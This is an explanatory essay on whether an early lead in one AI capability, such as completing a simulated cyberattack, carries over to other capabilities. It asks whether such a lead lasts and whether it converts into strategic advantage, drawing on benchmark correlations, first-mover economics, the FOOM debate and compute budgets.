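# Whether being first to one AI capability brings a lead in others, and what that means for strategic advantage

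## What a capability threshold, a lead and a strategic advantage are

Companies and governments that compete in artificial intelligence often take being first to a new capability as a sign that a developer is ahead in general, will stay ahead, and will be able to turn its lead into power. Evidence on whether this is true comes from tests of AI models, the economics of competition between firms, and the history of military technology.

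In April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, had it attack a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that reads this has to decide whether Anthropic is ahead in AI or only on this test.

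### Thresholds, leads and lags

Completing the simulated attack is an example of a capability threshold, a stated level of performance at some kind of task, which a system either reaches or does not. The first mover is the developer or country whose system reaches the threshold before any other. Who that is can depend on how the threshold is defined. AISI gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes), expected a larger budget to produce better results, and counted one success in ten attempts as solving the test. Mythos Preview would have fallen short if AISI had required success in half the attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, CAISI, reports that by the summer four publicly released closed models (models that people can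 use only through the developer) had solved the test, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. The developer of one of those models might well have been the first mover under the stricter threshold.

Knowing that a model has crossed one threshold also tells us little about whether it has crossed related ones. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulation AISI built around industrial control systems. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failure doesn't show what it could do with the industrial part.

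A lead is the distance between the first mover and whoever comes next. It can be measured in performance. For example, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, also Anthropic's, averaged 16. Time is usually more useful for strategy, and there are two ways to measure it. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's current performance. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current performance.

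If the leader on a 100-point test scores 50 in January and 80 in July, and the follower scores 50 in July, the backward-looking lag is six months. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to gain the next 30 points. At the leader's pace of five points a month, that is also six months. At half that pace, it is a year. A follower that can copy what the leader did might gain ten points a month and take only three months. The same backward-looking lag of six months can therefore occur when the lead is shrinking or growing. The forward-looking lag is a forecast until the follower reaches 80, when it becomes the backward-looking lag on that date.

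Such forecasts can go wrong quickly. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it expected that no other company would release a model with similar cyber abilities for six to 18 months. Less than a month later, AISI found that GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs and beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, but a difference of one success means very little with so few runs. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview in so short a time. Probably the two companies had been nearly level for a while, and the apparent lead was mostly a difference in release dates.

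Most published lags are backward-looking, since those can be measured without guessing. For example, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) trailed the closed ones by four to seven months. AISI got this figure by matching each open model with an older closed model of about equal skill. It warned that the figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, which is a question about the forward-looking lag.

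### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument that being first to one AI capability brings strategic advantage depends on three claims. The first is that whoever is ahead in one capability is ahead in others. The second is that leads last. The third is that better AI gives its holder more power, through better science, a larger economy or a stronger military.

Some people believe all of this, a position that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its adherents care most about AI's ability to do AI research. They think that if one developer automated this research first, even a small lead would grow until no one could catch up. That developer would then use its systems to design new weapons and defences, and could disable its rivals with little effort or risk. In their view, automated research almost entirely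 explains why the lead would become both broad and permanent.

Each of the three claims can be false while the other two are true. Suppose a country gets permanently ahead at breaking into computer networks and at nothing else. Its lead has not spread to other capabilities, yet it could read its rivals' messages and interfere with their power grids for decades. Or suppose one company's model is the best in the world at everything, but only for five weeks. Someone who acted quickly might gain real power from that lead, but a plan that relied on being ahead next year would fail. A country might also lead in every kind of AI for ten years without converting that lead into much advantage, because its army buys new equipment slowly and its firms don't change how they work.

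Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance and treats them as independent should give all three together about a 34% chance. Independence is a poor assumption, because a lead that lasts longer leaves more time to convert it, and if automated research works as described in the dominance doctrine, all three claims become more likely together. But the arithmetic shows why a person can find each claim plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

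Carry-over is the extent to which a lead in one capability goes with, or causes, a lead in others. It is much easier to show that leads occur together than that one causes another. Anthropic may have been first through the simulated attack because it had good researchers and a lot of compute (the processing power used to train and run models), which would help it just as much in mathematics or biology. The early success would then be a sign of general strength, useful to an intelligence analyst but not worth racing for in itself. But if skill at hacking or programming helps a developer build its next model, being first brings an advantage beyond that skill. AISI said that its comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks supports no inference about other capabilities.

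### A company's lead and a country's lead

GPT-5.5 erased most of Anthropic's lead on the simulated attack but did not change the American lead. Companies in one country can therefore be very close to each other while the country as a whole is well ahead. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the attack in one of ten attempts. China had then reached the threshold of completing the attack at least once, but it was still behind on average progress. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

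A government also does not automatically have the AI capabilities its companies have. This point is central to *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by the security analysts Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre. They count five AI races between the United States and China rather than one. Four are races to get ahead: to innovate, to bring AI into the national security agencies, to bring it into the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with AI infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should want to avoid. They think American companies have a narrow lead in innovation but that the country's position is much less secure in the other races. They write that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy slowly, while the Chinese state has a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability.

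Governments and companies can negotiate who gets access to a model, so a government can come to share partly in a company's lead, though on terms the company helps to set. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, and Axios cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House urged it not to add more, on national security grounds. OpenAI was meanwhile helping federal agencies and allied governments sign up for versions of its models with fewer restrictions on cyber work.

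### Where the ideas come from

The term "first-mover advantage" comes from research on firms. Business schools in the 1970s and early 1980s taught that the first company into a market would win it. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the evidence and described three ways a pioneer can benefit. It can stay ahead technologically by learning from experience or winning patent races, it can secure scarce resources before anyone else wants them, and its customers may find it costly to switch to a latecomer.

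The same review lists four ways the advantage passes to followers. They free-ride on the pioneer's investments. They wait until it is clear which technology works and what buyers want. A major change in the technology can let them enter the market. The pioneer may by then be too set in its habits to adapt.

Later studies mostly cast doubt on the advantage of being first. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and then dropped out of researchers' samples, so many celebrated "first movers" were really followers. In 2003 William Boulding and Markus Christen found that being first lowered long-run profits on average. European mobile phone companies that pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantage in both market share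 and profit when the third generation arrived. After almost four decades, Marvin Lieberman himself concludes that being first is better in some circumstances but that first movers do badly on balance.

*First mover advantage* (Lieberman 2010), an encyclopedia entry, makes two points that apply directly to AI. The first is that a technological lead is hard to keep where progress is rapid, because rivals have more chances to leap past the pioneer. The second is that a pioneer may succeed because of the skills that let it go first, in which case going first is a symptom of those skills and not the cause of its success. The research on firms is a limited guide, though, because it deals with profit, market share and survival, and not with war.

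In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the larger question of whether one project could pull ahead of the entire world in every capability. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might do this, and the two called the event "FOOM". By his definition, reproduced in the later essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, it would take weeks or hours and would be local, meaning that one system would end up far more intelligent than anything else.

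They disagreed even about what to compare such a system with. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's grouping self-improving AI with farming and industry. Hanson replied that he took his concepts from growth economics, where researchers had tested them for decades.

Yudkowsky argued that ability in one area can carry over to others. He wrote that human abilities come from shared machinery in the brain, much as toasters come from an economy that can also make dishwashers and light bulbs. A program can beat people at chess without that machinery, but one that did biological research as people do it would need nearly all of it, and could therefore learn many other jobs.

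Yudkowsky also argued that a lead might grow if a project creates most of its own progress. If a firm creates only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, a 50% improvement in its own research speeds it up by half a percent. A project that creates most of its own progress keeps most of the improvement and can use it to make further progress. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be like this because the AI programs of the time differed so much in design that nobody could transfer what one had learned to another. That premise is weaker now, because a rival can download an open-weight model with everything it has learned.

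Yudkowsky thought that whether a lead becomes overwhelming also depends on how abruptly the technology advances. If progress is smooth, nobody gets far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. If it is steeper, secrecy lets one participant pull away, and sharing prevents this. If it comes in sudden jumps, a single discovery can give one participant the option of taking over the world, however much everyone shared beforehand. He put AI in this last category. But he did not think a breakthrough was enough by itself to give a group power. A group that built self-replicating machines a week before its competitors would still have to design weapons or some means of governing, and a week might be far too short.

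Hanson disagreed, replying that any technology can look winner-take-all to people who expect others to treat it that way. He said that anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs a very good argument. He thinks governments habitually overestimate the advantage of going first. He added that a big technological change raises the variance of a contest's outcome, which helps whoever is behind.

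The most extreme form of strategic advantage is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means technological and other superiority sufficient "to achieve complete world domination", in the definition that Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes from the book. Bostrom argued from the length of technological lags that a single project might gain such an advantage. Strategic advantage in the ordinary sense comes in degrees, such as a stronger position in negotiations or the ability to win a war with heavy losses, and even much greater power may not bring control. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the far stronger side failed to get the political outcome it fought for. He also separates the claim that some AI could in principle give a superpower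 a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could build such an AI under present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment. People who urge the country to race need both claims to be true, but he says they usually assume both and argue only about the race itself.

Nobody holds such an advantage in December 2026. Three competing American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind.

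## Whether AI capabilities rise together

An AI model that is better than another at programming is usually better at mathematics, science questions and office work too. This is true of almost any two models released a year or more apart. It is much less reliable among the few leading models at any given time, which include those of a first mover's closest rivals.

### Correlations between benchmarks

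Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks on which researchers score many models. The simplest way to test whether abilities go together is to check whether models rank in the same order on two benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite order. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a large database of benchmark results, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Rankings on one coding test therefore predict rankings on another only a little better than rankings on a mathematics test do.

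Forty benchmarks make 780 pairs, so researchers often summarise them with principal component analysis. They put all the benchmarks on a common scale and find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance (the usual statistical measure of how much models differ). This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. If models differed only in overall ability, the first component would account for all the variance. With five unrelated benchmarks, it would account for about a fifth.

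*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) applied this method to models with at least eight scores each on benchmarks from 2023 or later. The first component, which Epoch AI calls general capability, accounted for about half the variance. It is close to a plain average because all the benchmarks had similar, positive weights. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may make abilities look more closely tied than they are.

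The second component was small, barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks that require a long series of actions, such as operating a computer or running a factory in a video game, and bad at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

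### The search for a general factor

Psychologists have used similar methods on people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Early attempts to apply these methods to language models gave conflicting results. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models in 2023 and found three factors, which they called language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found one factor that correlated with scores on every benchmark and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The *ADELE technical blog* takes this conflict as a sign that the result depends on which models and tests a researcher includes.

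Newer studies mostly find one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models and found one general factor across 10 benchmarks. They also adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. Scores on these tests correlated with scores on the standard benchmarks but revealed weaknesses that the benchmarks miss. In one test, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses points for reopening boxes needlessly. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it received the boxes as a picture, and 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. The general factor may therefore not cover abilities that the 10 benchmarks don't measure.

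Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Among the 19 models that had taken all five of the tests he relied on most, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60% for people. Part of the difference is that newer models are better at everything. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted the score that a model's release date would predict, the first component still accounted for 77%, so a model that beat its predicted score on one test usually did so on the others. But the 19 models included weak and strong ones from the same months, so the 77% figure doesn't measure how closely abilities are linked among the top competitors alone.

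Some abilities were more closely correlated than others. After controlling for release date, the correlation was 0.90 between school arithmetic and writing short programs, 0.86 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and only 0.47 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science questions.

Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities off against others. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, the ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the subtraction would produce a similar average whatever the models were like. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that add up to zero and vary about equally have an average correlation of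 about −0.25.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because one dimension captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$ and slope $a$.

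$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-a(C - D)]}$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases.

On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 would score 27%, one at 155 would score 73%, and one at 170 would score 98%. Above 170, the benchmark is nearly useless for telling models apart because they all get almost everything right.

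Epoch AI uses only the scores to estimate the model capabilities, test difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. The models don't all need to be scored on the same tests, because any model scored on both an easy test and a hard one helps show how far apart the two are in difficulty. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

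The ECI formula gives each model a single capability score for all benchmarks, so it assumes that abilities rise together. Epoch AI found that the formula predicts most benchmark scores well, which is evidence for that assumption. But Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being very good in its own field.

Epoch AI can measure such specialisation by holding the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimating a model's capability from one kind of benchmark. As its *Domain-specific ECI* explains, a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model at 160, and worse elsewhere. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirmed part of the older finding about Claudiness. Most generations of Claude were better at software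 engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores implied. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, both from early 2026, the shortfall in mathematics was less than one point.

### Why the correlation is weaker among rivals

Suppose a school tests the vocabulary and running speed of all its pupils, aged five to fifteen. The results will correlate strongly, because older children do better at both. Among the ten-year-olds alone, the correlation will be much weaker, so a teacher who knows which of two has the larger vocabulary can't say much about which is faster.

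Studies of AI models pool weak older models with much stronger recent ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* includes one benchmark with scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and those two would rank in the same order on nearly any test. The study gives this wide range of ability as one reason correlations are high even on benchmarks where current models differ, such as FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems.

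An illustrative calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let a model's ability in a domain be the sum of a general part, which is the same in every domain, and a specific part, which is independent from one domain to the next. Suppose that across all models the general part has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 15 points, and the specific part one of 4 points. The correlation between two domains is then

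$$r = \frac{15^2}{15^2 + 4^2} \approx 0.93$$

If both parts follow a bell curve, the chance that the better of two randomly chosen models in the first domain is also better in the second is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} \approx 0.88$$

If the general abilities of current rivals have a standard deviation of 3 points, and their specific strengths vary as much as before, the correlation between domains among these rivals falls to 9/25, or 0.36. The chance that the model ahead in one domain is also ahead in the other falls to 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A ten-point lead in one domain goes with an average lead of 3.6 points in the other, compared with 9.3 points among all models.

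Three points may be too high for the spread among rivals. Epoch AI gives the June 2023 version of GPT-4 an ECI of about 122 and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, about 159. But in the spring of 2026 the best publicly available models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 159.4, with overlapping margins of error. The four points for specific strengths are a guess, and Claude's recent results in mathematics suggest that the true figure could be lower. With two points instead of four, the correlation among rivals would be 0.69 and the chance 74%. A lead in one domain would then be useful evidence of a lead in the next, though still much weaker evidence than the correlation over all models suggests.

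Krakauer's data show the same pattern. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component accounts for over 90% of the variance when he pools models from all years. Among models from the same period, its share is 92% for March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the following six months and 64% after that. He attributes the decline to the arrival of models trained to reason at length, which improved some abilities more than others. However, the 64% figure comes from only four models, and by then the best models had nearly full marks on some of the older benchmarks, so small differences between them were partly due to chance.

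### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, the Chinese model that completed AISI's simulated network attack once in ten attempts, is a good test case. When Moonshot AI announced it in July 2026, the company promised frontier performance in coding, knowledge work and reasoning in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day and relied largely on Kimi K3's first place in a coding test and its high place in a ranking of text answers. Both results were real, but they covered only coding and text answers, while the headline was about AI in general.

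Kimi K3 was strong in some areas. It was rated 1,679 on a test of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see), ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. These ratings come from people's preferences between results, so they partly measure taste. But Kimi K3 also did well where taste matters less. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, puts it level with Fable 5 at writing efficient low-level code for AI chips. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks it second on a private benchmark of office work, with 1,543 to Fable 5's 1,574.

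In mathematics, however, Kimi K3 was far behind some American models. It solved about 39% of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while they solved close to 90%. It also scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

Kimi K3 was also weak at attacking software. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable American models achieved it for 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer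 would have got less from them. The assessment was preliminary and used a small set of tests.

Kimi K3 did have some hacking ability. It earned 32% of the available points on ExploitBench, mostly for reaching earlier stages of an attack. The security company Irregular also tested it on long, multi-step attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model had solved at the end of 2025. Kimi K3 solved some of them, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that the gap to the best models on such tasks may be shrinking. The two results are compatible because carrying out a long plan against a weakly defended network takes different skills from building a single difficult exploit. AISI had earlier found uneven hacking results for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on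 the 32-step attack. AISI could not tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at sustaining a long plan.

A model with scores as far apart as 39% and 90% may be less uneven than it looks. If two models are five points apart on the ECI, its formula gives the weaker one 22% and the stronger one 78% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty halfway between them. On a much easier benchmark, both would score nearly 100%. A model that is slightly behind in everything can therefore look equal on some tests and far behind on others.

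CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a mathematics contest for advanced high school students, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a test that requires translating whole programs into another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%. These two comparisons can't show whether GLM-5.2 is particularly weak at programming, or is weaker in general and the mathematics contest was too easy to reveal it.

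Differences in how models rank from one test to another are better evidence, since a single scale could produce them only by chance. Kimi K3's results included several. From early results, scaling01 estimated its ECI at 155.5, against 160 for Fable 5, yet it beat Fable 5 at front-end coding. It was behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, even though its estimated ECI was about the same as the 154 Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro. An analyst would have placed Kimi K3 at the frontier based on the coding results alone, but well behind it based on the exploit results alone.

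Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had similar strengths and weaknesses in late 2025. CAISI found that it scored about the same as GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%) and slightly higher on one mathematics contest, but much lower on exploiting known software flaws (50.5% against 65.6%). The company's models had therefore lagged in hacking for at least two generations.

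### What makes a model uneven

Some of the unevenness depends on who chooses the tests. Moonshot AI published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the benchmarks tested either vision or multi-step work with tools. None tested hacking, biology or chemistry skills that could be dangerous, and none was a serious test of mathematics, so readers of the announcement would have learned little about Kimi K3's weakest areas.

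Developers can also train their models to do well on well-known benchmarks. Z.ai, the company that developed GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the program-translation test, which no developer could prepare for because CAISI had written it and kept it private. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the ECI makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

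Real differences in ability come largely from what developers train their models to do. Anthropic concentrated on programming and multi-step work, and its models were unusually good at both but unexceptional at advanced mathematics. Training data also matter. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned from Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. That is a hypothesis, and Kimi K2 Thinking's similar profile would also fit a company that put little effort into hacking skills.

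Further training can fill such a gap quickly. In October 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by training Kimi K3 further. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists software security among the areas where the model excels. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that it matched Claude Mythos 5, released by Anthropic in June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model could complete the hardest one. These tests differ from ExploitBench, so they don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can now achieve arbitrary code execution in Chrome's engine. But anyone who concluded in July that Moonshot's models were good at coding and bad at hacking would have had to revise that view within five months.

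How much a first mover gains beyond its first capability depends on why abilities rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves its model at everything. Early language models looked like this, because training on ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models are good at many things only because customers want them to be and developers do the work for each one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, fits this world because it could only play Go.

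Benchmark scores would look much the same whether skills spread by themselves or rise together only because developers train for each of them. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the second, contingent explanation. It sees somewhat stronger evidence in the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, which they would need less if skills spread by themselves. Kimi K3's failures also support the contingent explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits either one, because Moonshot AI may have trained it specifically on security, or its hacking may have improved along with everything else. One could try to separate the two explanations by testing models on an unusual task that no developer has trained them for and checking whether the scores follow general capability, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

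The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Models that are good at programming tend to be good at mathematics, even after Krakauer's correction for release date, but the leader in one domain is often not the leader in another. Epoch AI expects that even in the contingent world, models will keep improving at most things together, as long as growth and investment let developers pay for the data and compute each improvement requires.

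## Compute and money as a common cause of leads

Improving AI costs money, whether capabilities rise together with larger training runs, which need compute, or only through separate work on each one, which needs staff, data and experiments. The developers with the largest budgets should therefore lead in many capabilities at once, without one lead causing another. This is the simplest explanation for why the same few companies keep reaching capability thresholds first.

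A large budget is therefore a common cause of many leads, just as age was a common cause of the schoolchildren's results. Suppose a rich developer's training run fails, and a poorer developer gets to a threshold just before it by luck. The rich developer still has its budget, so it should still be the favourite to reach the next threshold first. When leads come from budgets, being first is a sign of resources, and it predicts later leads only while those resources last.

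Resources can also change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Being first in one capability can still cause other leads if it brings in income that buys more hardware. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while demand for coding models surged.

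### The access effect and the performance effect

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. How much a larger budget still matters depends partly on who benefits from such savings, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) studied in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, the performance $p$ that a developer can reach depends on its investment $i$ in dollars.

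$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

The function $f_h$ converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function $f_a$ converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Pilz and his co-authors call their combination compute efficiency.

Rising efficiency has two effects. A given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, including for the largest spenders (the performance effect). Suppose a capability appears once a model passes some level of performance. The largest spender reaches that level first and may have a monopoly for a while. Later a mid-sized company can afford it, and eventually an individual can. By then the largest spender has moved on to something new, so a capability can spread to everyone while the same developer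 stays ahead.

The advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget barely improves accuracy and followers catch up. But in direct contests, such as automated trading, Pilz and colleagues expect a slightly better model to win a disproportionate share of the rewards.

### What a tenfold budget is worth in time

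The model includes no specific growth rates, but illustrative ones show how a difference in budgets becomes a lag. Suppose efficiency doubles every year, budgets stay constant, and the leader spends ten times as much as the follower. The follower can match the leader's present performance once efficiency has risen tenfold, which takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 years. The leader benefits from the same tenfold rise, so the lag stays at 3.3 years. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be 6.6 years behind.

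Growing budgets shorten this. If $R$ is the ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's, $e$ is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and $g$ is the factor by which the follower's budget grows, the forward-looking lag in years is

$$t = \frac{\log R}{\log (e \times g)}$$

If both developers triple their spending every year, the ratio stays at ten to one, but the follower's effective resources now grow sixfold a year and the lag falls to about 1.3 years. But if only the leader's budget triples every year, the ratio triples too, and the forward-looking lag grows by about 1.6 years each year. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest spenders had historically increased their investment much faster than everyone else.

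Borrowed methods shorten the lag by letting the follower do more with its budget. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A follower that learns which experiments worked can skip many of the others. If it needs only a third of what the leader spent, the effective ratio falls from 10:1 to 3.3:1, and the lag falls to 1.7 years with constant budgets or eight months with tripling ones. Secrecy lengthens the lag. OpenAI published its methods for GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. A follower whose methods are a year out of date faces an effective ratio of 20:1.

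A slowdown in spending would therefore make leads last longer, as long as the ratio stayed the same. Such a slowdown may be coming, because AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that the leading developers can outgrow the rest of the industry for only a few more years before they use most of the world's AI chips. For them to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year.

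### Who has the compute and the money

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same processing power. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the five American developers with the most, covering research, training and the running of finished models in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
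| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

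Anthropic was only third in compute, yet four months later its model was the first to complete AISI's simulated network attack. This is only weak evidence against the common-cause explanation, because at the example's sixfold yearly growth, OpenAI's advantage of about 1.5 to 1 equals less than three months of growth. Better research or an earlier release date could easily outweigh that. Compute explains why only a few companies are likely to be first, but it is much less useful for predicting which of them will be.

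The gap between the United States and China is larger. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates, based on customs records, that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 at just over 5%, but that figure excludes smuggled chips.

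American companies also invest far more than Chinese ones. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, but this overstates spending on frontier models because much of it will go to cloud customers and to systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements.

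### How chip export controls work

The United States tries to target this common cause directly. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. If compute raises every capability, less compute should hold China back in all of them, and officials don't have to guess which will matter.

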